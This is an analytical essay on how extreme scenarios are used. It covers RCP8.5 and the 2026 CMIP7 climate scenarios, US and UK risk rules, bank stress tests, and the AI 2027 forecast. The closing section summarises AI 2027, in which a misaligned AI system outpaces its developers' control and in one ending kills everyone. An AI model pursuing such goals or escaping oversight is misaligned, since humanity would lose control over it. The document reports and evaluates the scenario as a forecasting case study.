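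The four pathways are numbered by their *radiative forcing* in 2100, which is roughly the extra energy that human emissions trap, in watts per square metre. Some readers mistake this number for a temperature. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, places RCP8.5 at about the 90th percentile of the *baseline* scenarios then available, which assume no climate policy. About one baseline in ten was higher, but that share is not a probability, just as the share of energy scenarios with a solar boom was not.

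In RCP8.5, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The population grows quickly, and when oil runs short, people turn coal into fuel for their vehicles. The scenario seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50%.

In 2013 the IPCC estimated that RCP8.5 would warm the planet by 4.3°C above pre-industrial levels by the last two decades of the century, with a likely range of 3.2°C to 5.4°C. In its next assessment, the best estimate for the successor scenario, SSP5-8.5, was 4.4°C. SSP5-8.5 has the same level of forcing but adds an economic storyline. Most people in the later debate treated the two as one scenario.

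### How it came to mean "business as usual"

"Business as usual" can mean what would happen without climate policy or what will happen if the world carries on as it is. RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, but so did other baselines, some of which had emissions as low as those in RCP4.5, the second-lowest pathway. RCP8.5 was therefore a high estimate even for a world without climate policy.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute the confusion partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Schmidt's account suggests that communication was poor because climate modellers had little need to ask whether anyone would burn that much coal. Their models respond to the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, regardless of how it got there. A biologist who used their results to study crops was even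 further removed from the coal assumptions, and might call RCP8.5 "business as usual" and RCP2.6 "climate action". Readers would then take the difference between the two projected harvests as the benefit of climate policy.

Some senior scientists defended the label. In 2021 Chris Field, who had co-chaired an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that people had long described RCP8.5 as a "business-as-usual" pathway with no climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate". They had a point in the first sense of the phrase, although RCP8.5 was only one of many such pathways. But by 2021 governments had adopted some climate policies, so a world without any was no longer business as usual.

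Users outside science paid even less attention to the conditions attached to the scenario. According to RealClimate, consultants and banks treated the standard projections as predictions, and people planning for climate adaptation often assumed that a specific pathway was the most likely outcome. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped design emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". But its designers had not published a probability, so users made their own guesses. Schneider had already objected in 2001 to publishing scenarios without probabilities.

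### The argument over how likely it was

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for a fivefold increase in coal use, and called such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely". In a 2020 *Nature* article, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

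Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario the same year. They pointed out that the world's total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed close to the total in RCP8.5, and argued that the scenario was still the best match until the middle of the century. The total matters more than the emissions of any one year because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time.

However, cumulative emissions diverge slowly between pathways. If annual emissions grow by 1.2% a year, they roughly triple in 90 years, as in RCP8.5. Cumulative emissions are then only about 9% higher after 15 years than if annual emissions had stayed flat, but 78% higher after 90 years. A close match in cumulative emissions in 2020 was therefore weak evidence about 2100. Annual emissions are a better early sign of divergence, and they had flattened. They roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s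 but have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade.

In the climate science volume of its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC said there was a low likelihood of emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. It still used SSP5-8.5 as the top of its range, so a reader who looked only at the charts would have seen this extreme scenario drawn as prominently as the others.

Also in 2021, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. and Ritchie published a long critique of how researchers had used such scenarios. In *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, Pielke (2026) summarises the critique by comparing this use to giving someone who asks about tomorrow's weather for a picnic a flawless forecast for Mars. The comparison is fair to studies that used RCP8.5 to estimate the damage we should expect, but not to studies of what 4°C of warming would do, because that much warming could still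 happen.

### The scenarios of April 2026

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven new scenarios, which modelling centres around the world will run in time for the IPCC's next report. The highest scenario, called High, has emissions "as high as plausible". In this scenario, nationalism and trade barriers lead governments to abandon their climate policies, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper.

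Van Vuuren and colleagues give three reasons for calling the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible: the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions. *New global emission scenarios*, a statement from van Vuuren's university, Utrecht, adds that the recent trend alone lowers the projections. A pathway that starts from actual 2023 emissions has less time to climb than one that was already rising steeply in 2015.

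The new top scenario, High, has about half the emissions of the old one, SSP5-8.5. *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (Aris, 2026) cites Carbon Brief's figures from the final data, which put emissions between 2024 and 2100 at 3,820 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in High and roughly 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) calculates that High leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100. The top scenarios of the three previous generations all led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C.

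The figures for High depend a good deal on who does the modelling. The April article used simplified placeholder data, which energy modellers later replaced with the final numbers. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, compares the two versions, counting only emissions from fossil fuels. The total for High up to 2100 fell by 21% within a few months, from 4,349 billion tonnes to 3,438 billion. The drop came from replacing the placeholder data with modelled results, not from new information about coal. Several models produced a version of each scenario, and the organisers chose one version of each as the standard (*ScenarioMIP-CMIP7 IAM quantification*, 2026).

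Van Vuuren and colleagues admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement, and they decline to give any of the seven scenarios a probability because they think the available methods for estimating one depend on assumptions that too few of their peers share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", which is itself a rough judgement of probability. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between.

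To keep their scenarios from being misread as forecasts, as RCP8.5 was, van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium, which keeps the policies of 2025 in place for the rest of the century, is not a "most likely" scenario. Planners may well use Medium as a forecast anyway, just as Shell's managers did with the middle one of three scenarios. That forecast would be close to van Vuuren's own opinion, since he told McSweeney and colleagues that the world is on course for 2.5°C to 3°C, and Medium reaches 2.9°C. Publishing that opinion beside the scenarios, with a range and a warning about how uncertain it is, would have been more useful to planners than asking them not to treat Medium as a forecast.

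### Reactions to the change

In his post of 16 May 2026, Trump wrote that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections under RCP8.5 were wrong. (His administration had already singled out the scenario in an executive order a year earlier.) McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC neither writes nor owns emissions scenarios and had published no such admission. They add that a scenario isn't a prediction, so calling RCP8.5 wrong misrepresents its purpose.

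The last point is a good defence of the people who designed RCP8.5, but it doesn't excuse those who called it the likely outcome. A paper that described 4.3°C of warming as the result of "business as usual" was making a prediction, which now looks too high.

Pielke thinks the change is the most important development in climate research in decades. In *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026), he writes that tens of thousands of research papers, as well as government policies and regulations, relied on scenarios that "describe impossible futures". He is right that much of this work needs checking, but "impossible" is too strong. Van Vuuren and colleagues called the emissions implausible, which they define as very unlikely. A shortage of coal comes closest to making such emissions impossible, but whether there is a shortage depends on which deposits we count. Even the new High scenario would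 require burning far more fossil fuel than the reserves that companies can profitably extract today, though less than the estimated total in the ground.

Pielke also thinks the High scenario is still too high. He, Ritchie and Matthew Burgess had earlier selected the scenarios they judged plausible from a database of more than a thousand, and forcing in those scenarios reached at most about 6 watts per square metre in 2100. The April version of High reached 6.7. He considers its population assumptions ridiculous and complains that nobody systematically tests whether these scenarios are plausible. The designers themselves call plausibility subjective, which makes his complaint hard to answer. His own upper limit also depends on a judgement about which scenarios to keep.

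Schmidt describes the new scenarios as a routine update that everyone in the field had expected for years. Each round of modelling gets new scenarios because emissions, policies and prices have changed since the last one, and he says people who present the update as a confession are acting in bad faith. He is convincing about the timetable, but a planned update can still contain an important change of view, and this one lowers the top of the range for the first time in four generations of scenarios.

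Pielke and the scenario designers also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. Pielke denies that cheaper renewables or climate policy explain the change. Hausfather and colleagues take a middle position: they suspect that a tripling of emissions was never very plausible, even in 2011, but think that a doubling was.

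Whether the world was heading for RCP8.5 affects how much credit climate policy and clean technology deserve. If it was, they have lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues instead compare today's policies with the average published baseline, which gives a reduction of about 0.7°C. An average of published scenarios isn't a forecast either, as they more or less accept when they call the true figure unknowable. But two organisations that projected warming before the 2015 Paris climate agreement got 3.5°C and 3.6°C, close to the baselines' average of 3.5°C, so 0.7°C is much easier to defend than 1.7°C.

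Trump's post did not mention that the new set also drops the lowest-warming scenarios. Governments agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the old set included pathways that came close to doing so throughout the century. In the new set's lowest scenario, warming peaks at around 1.8°C mid-century and falls back close to 1.5°C by 2100, with the help of machines, forests and other methods that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The designers removed both the most hopeful and the most alarming scenarios because actual emissions had followed neither. Schmidt remarks that people seem less bothered by the loss of the low end.

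### High warming from lower emissions

Warming could reach an improbably high level even if emissions don't, because scientists don't know exactly how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, or how much extra carbon will stay in the air as soils and oceans warm. Hausfather and colleagues ran the emissions of a provisional Medium scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The median warming in 2100 was 2.8°C, but 5% of the results were above 3.7°C and about 2% reached 4°C.

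RCP8.5 is therefore one route to extreme warming, as infected seed was one route for the crop disease. The chance of warming by 4°C or more is the chance of each emissions pathway, multiplied by the chance of that much warming if the world follows it, and added up. In this table only the 2% comes from Hausfather and colleagues, and the other figures are invented:

| Emissions | Chance of these emissions | Chance that they lead to 4°C or more by 2100 | Contribution |
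|---|---|---|---|
| As in RCP8.5 | 0.5% | 70% | 0.35% |
| As in High | 10% | 12% | 1.2% |
| As in Medium | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Lower | 39.5% | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

The total chance of 4°C is a little over 2.5%. If the planner rules out RCP8.5 altogether, it falls only to about 2.2%, so it would still be a mistake to ignore 4°C. Treating RCP8.5 as business as usual would have been a far bigger mistake, because she would have put the chance at 70%.

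Warming also continues after 2100 for as long as people emit carbon dioxide. Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance that warming in the Medium scenario exceeds 4°C by 2150. According to Utrecht University, the High scenario reaches the old top scenario's 2100 temperature around 2150. Someone designing a dam to last 150 years still has to consider that temperature.

### Where the extreme pathway helped and where it misled

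RCP8.5 worked well as an input for testing climate models. Temperatures and rainfall vary naturally from year to year, and a large increase in greenhouse gases makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from that variation. The IPCC's sixth assessment also described the world at 2°C, 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging results from many models at the point when each reached that temperature. SSP5-8.5 was the only scenario in which enough models reached 3°C and 4°C. A researcher studying rainfall at 4°C can use those results even if they doubt the scenario's assumptions about coal use.

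Schmidt's other example is weaker. None of the Greenland ice sheet models that researchers ran melted ice as fast as satellites and other instruments had observed, even under RCP8.5. He suggests that if a model responds too little, an excessive input may give a more realistic answer. That works only if the two errors happen to be about the same size, which a planner cannot know. A planner would do better to add an allowance for the missing melting and state it openly, as the planners of the Thames defences did with their extreme scenario.

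An extreme pathway is also suitable for stress-testing infrastructure. Suppose it would cost an extra £1 million to build a railway bridge that is safe at 4.5°C of warming, and £100 million to rebuild the bridge later. If the stronger design avoids the rebuild completely, it pays for itself when the chance of that much warming during the bridge's life is above 1%. An engineer can use RCP8.5 to find out what would break the bridge, but she needs another source to estimate whether the chance is above 1%.

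Using the same pathway for the central estimate of damage is misleading. Suppose floods would cost a country £1 billion a year at 3°C and £4 billion at 4.5°C. If the higher figure has a 2% chance and the lower one 98%, the average cost is £1.06 billion a year. An economist who treats RCP8.5 as the expected future would report £4 billion, almost four times that average, and a finance minister may then approve flood defences that cost more than they save. If a newspaper later finds the mistake, voters may also stop believing the £1 billion estimate.

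Which scenario counts as a stress test depends on who is at risk. Aris notes that banks and insurers have used the old pathways as their stress case, and that the revision matters to anyone financing energy assets with a 25-year life. A world like RCP8.5 is a severe case for the insurer of a seaside hotel, but a bank that has lent money to a coal mine would benefit from a fivefold rise in coal use. The bank's severe case is a future in which the world stops buying coal.

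Many of these users were also working with old information. Schmidt complains that revising the pathways seems to take a decade, and thinks annual updates would be possible if funders made them a priority. Annual emissions had begun to fall below those in RCP8.5 by the mid-2010s, but its successor remained the top of the standard range until 2026. A planner who had written down in 2012 what level of emissions would make her drop RCP8.5 as a central estimate could have dropped it years before the modellers did.

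## Official rules on which extreme scenarios count

The designers of RCP8.5 left users to work out the scenario's purpose, and many users got it wrong. Some institutions try to prevent such mistakes with written rules on which extreme scenarios officials must consider, whether they must state a likelihood, and what decisions they may base on the result.

### The American worst-case rule

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, an American federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that could significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that supervised this process, required agencies to obtain any important missing information unless the cost was exorbitant. If an agency couldn't obtain the information and still wanted to proceed, it had to analyse the worst case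 and indicate how likely it was. The Federal Register (1986), the government's official journal, reprints the rule in full.

In 1983 a court held that the army engineers responsible for a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, had to analyse what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo in the bay, however unlikely they thought that was. Courts in the western states applied the rule to herbicides as well, so agencies that considered a spray safe still had to discuss what would happen if it caused cancer.

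Agencies and businesses complained about the rule. In 1983 the Council proposed applying it only to events above an initial threshold of probability. Objectors replied that this would weaken the analysis of improbable but severe events, which the rule was meant to cover, and the Council dropped the idea. It then rewrote the rule. Of the 184 comments on its draft, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups.

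The 1986 version dropped the term "worst case" and required agencies to evaluate impacts with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it was not "pure conjecture". The analysis also had to stay within the "rule of reason", the courts' term for applying the Act with common sense. The Council explained that the old duty could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". This is a fair complaint, because a critic can always add another disaster to a scenario. If a tanker loses its cargo, the critic can add a second tanker, then a hurricane. Requiring evidence limits which of these additions an agency has to analyze.

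But the Council also removed the duty to indicate a probability, and only encouraged agencies to give one when the data were fairly reliable. The evidence test, like Betz's concept of a verified possibility, concerns whether something could happen. A catastrophe can pass it whether its chance is one in 100 or one in a billion, and readers of the impact statement might not learn which. The Council had reason to fear that agencies would invent numbers, but it could have let them give a wide range or explain why they had no estimate.

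The federal appeals court for the western states kept requiring worst-case analyses anyway. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) explains that the judges believed the duty came from the Act itself, so the Council could not remove it by changing its regulations. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a planned ski resort in Washington State, which opponents feared would harm a herd of mule deer. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the justices ruled unanimously that the Forest Service did not have to write a worst-case analysis. They accepted the Council's argument that such analyses gave too much weight to highly speculative harms. They also held that the Act prohibits only uninformed decisions, not unwise ones, so an agency could still approve a project after honestly describing a catastrophe it might cause.

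FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* lists the 1986 wording, under a new section number, as still the rule in January 2025. That spring, on President Trump's instructions, the Council withdrew all its regulations under the Act and left agencies to write their own procedures. The Act still requires agencies to cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide rule now explicitly includes improbable catastrophes among them. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer to agencies on how far such studies should go. An agency that leaves out the tanker spill is therefore less likely to lose in court than it was before these changes.

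### The executive order on "gold standard" science

Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, sets a more general rule for how federal employees use scientific information in decisions of every kind. Its opening section gives agencies' reliance on RCP8.5 as an example of misuse, on the grounds that the scenario is a worst case with highly unlikely assumptions about coal.

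Under the order, employees must be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" ones only when these are required by law or otherwise pertinent to the agency's action.

The first instruction is good and would have helped many readers of RCP8.5 studies. It restores something like the indication of probability that the Council dropped in 1986. The second is much harder to apply because the order doesn't define "highly unlikely" and allows an exception for anything "pertinent". Suppose a dam has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would cause $10 billion in damage. Over 50 years the chance of failure is about 0.5%, so the expected loss is about $50 million, and a $20 million repair that removes the danger is worth making. Under the order, one official could call the failure pertinent and pay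 for the repair, while another could call it highly unlikely and refuse.

It therefore matters who settles such disagreements. The order has each agency put a senior appointee in charge of alleged violations, and thousands of scientists signed an open letter objecting that political appointees could use this power to suppress or punish research they disliked. Supporters can reply that somebody has to enforce any standard, and that scientists already accept most of the order's principles, such as reproducible results and honest statements of uncertainty. But the critics' worry applies especially to improbable scenarios, because the rule contains no number and an appointee can therefore exclude a scenario just by calling it overly precautionary.

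### Britain's national risk assessment

The British government uses numbers in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified ranking of dangers to the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. The National Risk Register is the public version. For each danger, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which leaves out what *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) calls "highly unlikely extremes". They then estimate how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do.

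Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes risks more than two years away, and those with less than a one-in-100,000 chance a year. They argue that this leaves out the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. An undated method document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) confirms both limits, with an important exception. A risk needed a credible possibility of occurring within two years. In general, this meant either evidence of at least a one-in-100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and the capability and that the country was vulnerable. A terrorist plot could therefore qualify without anyone estimating its probability. (The document also writes the floor as 0.00001%, which is a hundred times too low.)

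The two-year limit is partly out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the assessment completed in 2022, gives five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. The 2026 guide keeps both periods, on the reasoning that malicious threats change much faster. Its five bands of likelihood are:

| Score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
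|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The published scale has no minimum. If the old floor still applies, a natural hazard can enter the lowest band with a chance of only 0.005% over five years, a fortieth of the band's upper limit. That floor is equivalent to about 0.001% a year. A catastrophe with a 1% chance next year is a thousand times more likely than that, so the floor can't be excluding the AI risks that worry Mengesha and colleagues.

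According to the same document, officials could also set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it, because its description was too specific, or because a more likely risk would have similar effects. The last two reasons are sensible for a list meant for general planning, but the first is a problem because there may be little evidence for any estimate, high or low, of an unprecedented danger. Officials put such risks "under review", which keeps them on a list but gives nobody a scenario to plan for. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, which drew on twelve interviews with civil servants, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

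The main ranking also excludes slow-moving dangers. The 2026 guide classes climate change, antibiotic resistance and the evolving effects of artificial intelligence as *chronic* risks. Officials assess these by a separate method because they think continuous problems need policy changes more than an emergency response. That reasoning suits the gradual effects of AI on jobs, but not a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would be an emergency by the guide's definition. The guide partly addresses this by requiring officials to show how chronic risks affect sudden ones, for example when AI makes cyber attacks faster.

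The way officials define a worst case also changes how likely it looks. Suppose that over five years there is a 10% chance of a flood that damages 10,000 homes, a 2% chance of one that damages 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of one that damages a million. Flooding then scores 4, 3 or 1 for likelihood on the government's scale, depending on which flood officials describe. Two departments with equally dangerous risks can get very different scores because one wrote a more extreme scenario. The government's chief scientific advisers raised this problem in July 2019. Hammond (2019) agreed in a Cabinet Office letter, *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, that it should be one of two priorities, along with how to assess risks that depend on each other.

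Many different floods are possible, so a single point on a chart can't fully represent flood risk. Officials could publish two or three scenarios for each risk, each with its own likelihood, as they already do for a few. In its progress report to the Covid inquiry, the UK government (2025) said it planned to review how to make such variations more prominent. It had also begun a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios.

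The scores have a fairly modest effect. Under the method document, the most serious risks get specific plans, and officials can plan for the others by preparing for the consequences they share, such as power cuts or mass casualties. The Treasury doesn't have to spend money on a risk because it scores high, and it can still spend money on one that scores low. Members of the Lords committee still thought that the system misdirected attention. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one of them complained that the government rarely thought more than two years ahead and had a bias against unlikely but severe risks.

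The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* says that the scenarios are not predictions of the most likely events. Even a minister can overlook this. When asked about climate tipping points, Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that the register covers sudden events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". Most of these events are unlikely. The top likelihood band starts at 25%, and many of the risks are in bands below 5%.

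### Bank stress tests

American bank regulators attach much heavier consequences to an improbable scenario, and they don't state its probability. Each year the Federal Reserve, the central bank, publishes a scenario in which the economy slumps and calculates how much large banks would lose. It describes the scenario as hypothetical and not a forecast. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by about 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by about 40%.

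Those figures come from a rule of thumb based on past recessions. Under its published guidelines, the Federal Reserve normally assumes that unemployment in the scenario rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. The assumed rise is therefore larger when the economy is doing well. The Federal Reserve chose this design because banks tend to take the most risk in good times.

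The test results determine how much extra capital each bank must hold, called its *stress capital buffer*. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12% to 8.5% at the lowest point of the test. The regulator adds a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 percentage points, to this 3.5-point fall, which makes a buffer of 4%. The buffer is never below 2.5%, however well the bank does. In ordinary times the bank must then hold 8.5%, the basic minimum of 4.5% plus the buffer, or face limits on dividends and bonuses. The Federal Reserve did not use the 2026 scenario to reset buffers, leaving the existing ones in place while it took public comments on its models.

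This arrangement still depends on an implicit judgment about probability. Banks that hold more capital may lend less or charge more, and the extra capital is worth more against a slump that comes every 30 years than against one that comes every 3,000. The regulators have made that trade-off by choosing a severity close to the worst recessions people remember, a choice they can defend without claiming to know the odds.

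Like Britain's influenza plan, the test can also be built around the wrong kind of severe scenario. The main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a deep recession with low interest rates, as in earlier slumps. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the test, but regulators would have learned little about its danger from rising rates if it had passed under those scenarios.

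### Searching for the worst plausible loss

In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (2009), Thomas Breuer and three colleagues proposed a way to avoid missing such a danger. An analyst sets a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and has a computer search all scenarios within that limit for the largest loss, rather than writing a scenario and calculating its loss.

They measure implausibility by how far a scenario lies from the expected outcome, taking account of how much each price usually moves and which prices move together. For two prices, the distance *d* is given by

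d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two moves, each counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much something varies), and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If two prices normally move together, a scenario in which they move apart is farther away than one in which both fall.

A portfolio is *linear* if each further fall in a price costs it the same amount as the last one. For such a portfolio the search has a simple answer. The worst loss within a distance *k*, measured from the expected value, is

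worst loss = k × standard deviation of the portfolio's value

To see why, we can rescale the prices so that they all vary equally and independently. The permitted scenarios then form a ball of radius *k*. Because the portfolio is linear, its losses grow at a steady rate in each direction, so the worst scenario is on the ball's surface, in the direction where losses grow fastest. That maximum rate is the portfolio's standard deviation.

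Suppose a bank owns bonds whose total value has a standard deviation of £3 million and shares with one of £5 million, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The standard deviation of the whole portfolio is √(3² + 5² + 2 × 0.5 × 3 × 5), or £7 million. With *k* set at 3, the worst permitted loss is £21 million. An analyst can compare this with two scenarios that someone might write by hand:

| Scenario | Loss on bonds | Loss on shares | Total loss | Distance |
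|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst within the limit | £7.1 million | £13.9 million | £21 million | 3.0 |
| Shares fall by three standard deviations, bonds don't move | £0 | £15 million | £15 million | 3.5 |
| Both fall by three standard deviations | £9 million | £15 million | £24 million | 3.5 |

A crash in shares alone is both less plausible and less damaging than the scenario the search finds, though it may seem the natural one to test. A bank that prepared only for that crash would be £6 million short in the scenario the search finds. The search also shows that most of the loss comes from the bank's shares, so the bank should look at those first. Breuer and his colleagues call a scenario useful when it shows a bank where to look in this way.

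The probability of exceeding the limit *k* depends on the number of prices. If prices follow the bell curve, the chance of landing beyond a distance of 3 is about 1% with two prices but 53% with ten, because with more prices there are more ways for something unusual to happen. The chance that this particular portfolio loses more than three standard deviations is about one in 740 in either case. These probabilities and the limit itself also depend on standard deviations and correlations that analysts estimate from the past. In a panic, prices that normally move separately often fall together, and extreme moves are more common than the bell curve implies, so the analyst can set the limit in the wrong place even though the method searches thoroughly within it.

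### High-impact, low-probability analysis

Intelligence analysts may stop thinking about an event once they have agreed that it is unlikely. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, and the Shah fled the country five months later.

A 2009 CIA handbook of analytical techniques describes how to do *high-impact, low-probability analysis*. Analysts first define the unlikely event clearly and explain why it would matter. They then work out one or more plausible ways it could happen, including possible triggers such as a leader's sudden death. For each way, they list signs that the event is becoming more likely and look for anything that might prevent it.

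Analysts can write a separate paper on the improbable event without arguing that it is probable. Their agency's main estimate can still call the event unlikely, and under American intelligence standards it should express the likelihood in words tied to ranges of percentages. The separate paper gives intelligence collectors and policymakers a list of things to watch for. For Iran in 1978, the list might have included soldiers refusing to fire on crowds and strikes by oil workers. That list is easy to write in hindsight, and nobody can show that it would have changed American policy at the time.

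Keeping the two papers apart protects the estimate from the inflated probabilities that Tetlock found in his Canada exercise, but only partly, because the same people may read or write both. It also creates a risk that nobody will be responsible for changing the main estimate if the signs start to appear. The agency could then have a good list of warnings and an official judgement that doesn't reflect them. An agency can deal with this by setting a trigger, for instance by requiring analysts to reconsider their estimate if three of the ten signs appear.

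### Comparing the rules

The rules differ most in what a scenario may be used to decide:

| Rule | Must officials state a likelihood? | Where is the cut-off? | What may the scenario decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental rule, 1978 | Yes, at least roughly | None in numbers | What an agency discloses and weighs before going ahead |
| US environmental rule, 1986 to 2025 | No, only encouraged | Credible scientific evidence | What an agency discloses |
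| US executive order, 2025 | Yes | "Highly unlikely", with exceptions | Any agency decision, if the scenario gets past the cut-off |
| British risk assessment | Yes, in five bands | One in 100,000 a year in the older document, or intent and capability for attacks | Which emergencies get specific plans |
| Federal Reserve stress test | No | Severity similar to bad past recessions | How much capital a bank must hold |
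| Breuer and colleagues | No, but a distance | Chosen by the analyst | Which holdings to reduce or insure |
| High-impact, low-probability analysis | No, since the main estimate covers it | A believable route to the event | What to watch for |

Regulators give no probability for a stress-test scenario, even though banks may have to hold billions of dollars in capital because of it. This is workable because capital absorbs losses from any cause, so the exact scenario matters less. A bank that holds enough for the hypothetical slump is also safer in a milder one, and partly protected against a fraud or a war that the scenario left out.

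The minister's national switch to a resistant crop would cost £12 billion and do nothing against a flood or a different disease, so she can't justify it just by pointing to a severe scenario and declaring that the country should be able to survive it. She also needs to show how likely the scenario is. A 5% chance within two years is far above the minimum in the British rules, so she could get as far as writing the plan if her forecasters can produce evidence for that estimate. If they can't, officials would put the disease under review, and she could still ask for a list of signs to watch for at the ports.

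## AI scenarios with short timelines

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published by five authors in April 2025, describes artificial intelligence overtaking people at nearly all mental work by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs a small research group called the AI Futures Project. Few improbable scenarios get as close to policymakers as this one has. US Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in an interview in May 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management in September 2026.

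### The story and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. In 2025, OpenBrain builds enormous data centres, while the AI assistants on sale are still unreliable. Each new system then helps to build the next. During 2027, AI fully automates coding, then takes over AI research, and finally reaches *superintelligence*, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks.

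By then a system called Agent-4 is speeding up OpenBrain's research fiftyfold, but the company can't tell whether Agent-4 is *aligned*, that is, whether it has the goals its makers intended. OpenBrain may lose control of its AI if it carries on, but a Chinese competitor is two months behind, so shutting Agent-4 down may end OpenBrain's lead.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain carries on developing its AI, which eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops in time and builds safer systems, but a small group of people gains enormous power. *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030. If the AI is aligned, a few dozen technology executives and government officials could end up in charge, which Alexander calls "technofeudalism".

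The two endings share most of their steps, so someone who thinks engineers will solve alignment can reject the first but still has to worry about the second. But if AI can't speed up its own development much, neither would happen anywhere near this soon.

*AI 2027* draws on trends, expert feedback and about 25 exercises in which people acted out the main roles. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the authors knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through. They described theirs as one of many possible futures, but also wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In the terms used here, *AI 2027* is a scenario that its authors also offered as a forecast.

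### What the date meant

In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had written much the same on launch day. By then, Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, had already moved from 2027 to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because changing it would have been annoying and 2027 was still his most likely year.

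Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion was 2028, so he put the chance of one by the end of 2027 below 50%. Other members of the AI 2027 team expected it later. A reader who missed this could easily think the team considered an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 probable.

The same reader would also be misled by newspaper reports in January 2026 that the authors had moved their dates back. Qubit's Hungarian headline, *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), translates roughly as "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the authors' correction, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* had compared the old modal year with new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was.

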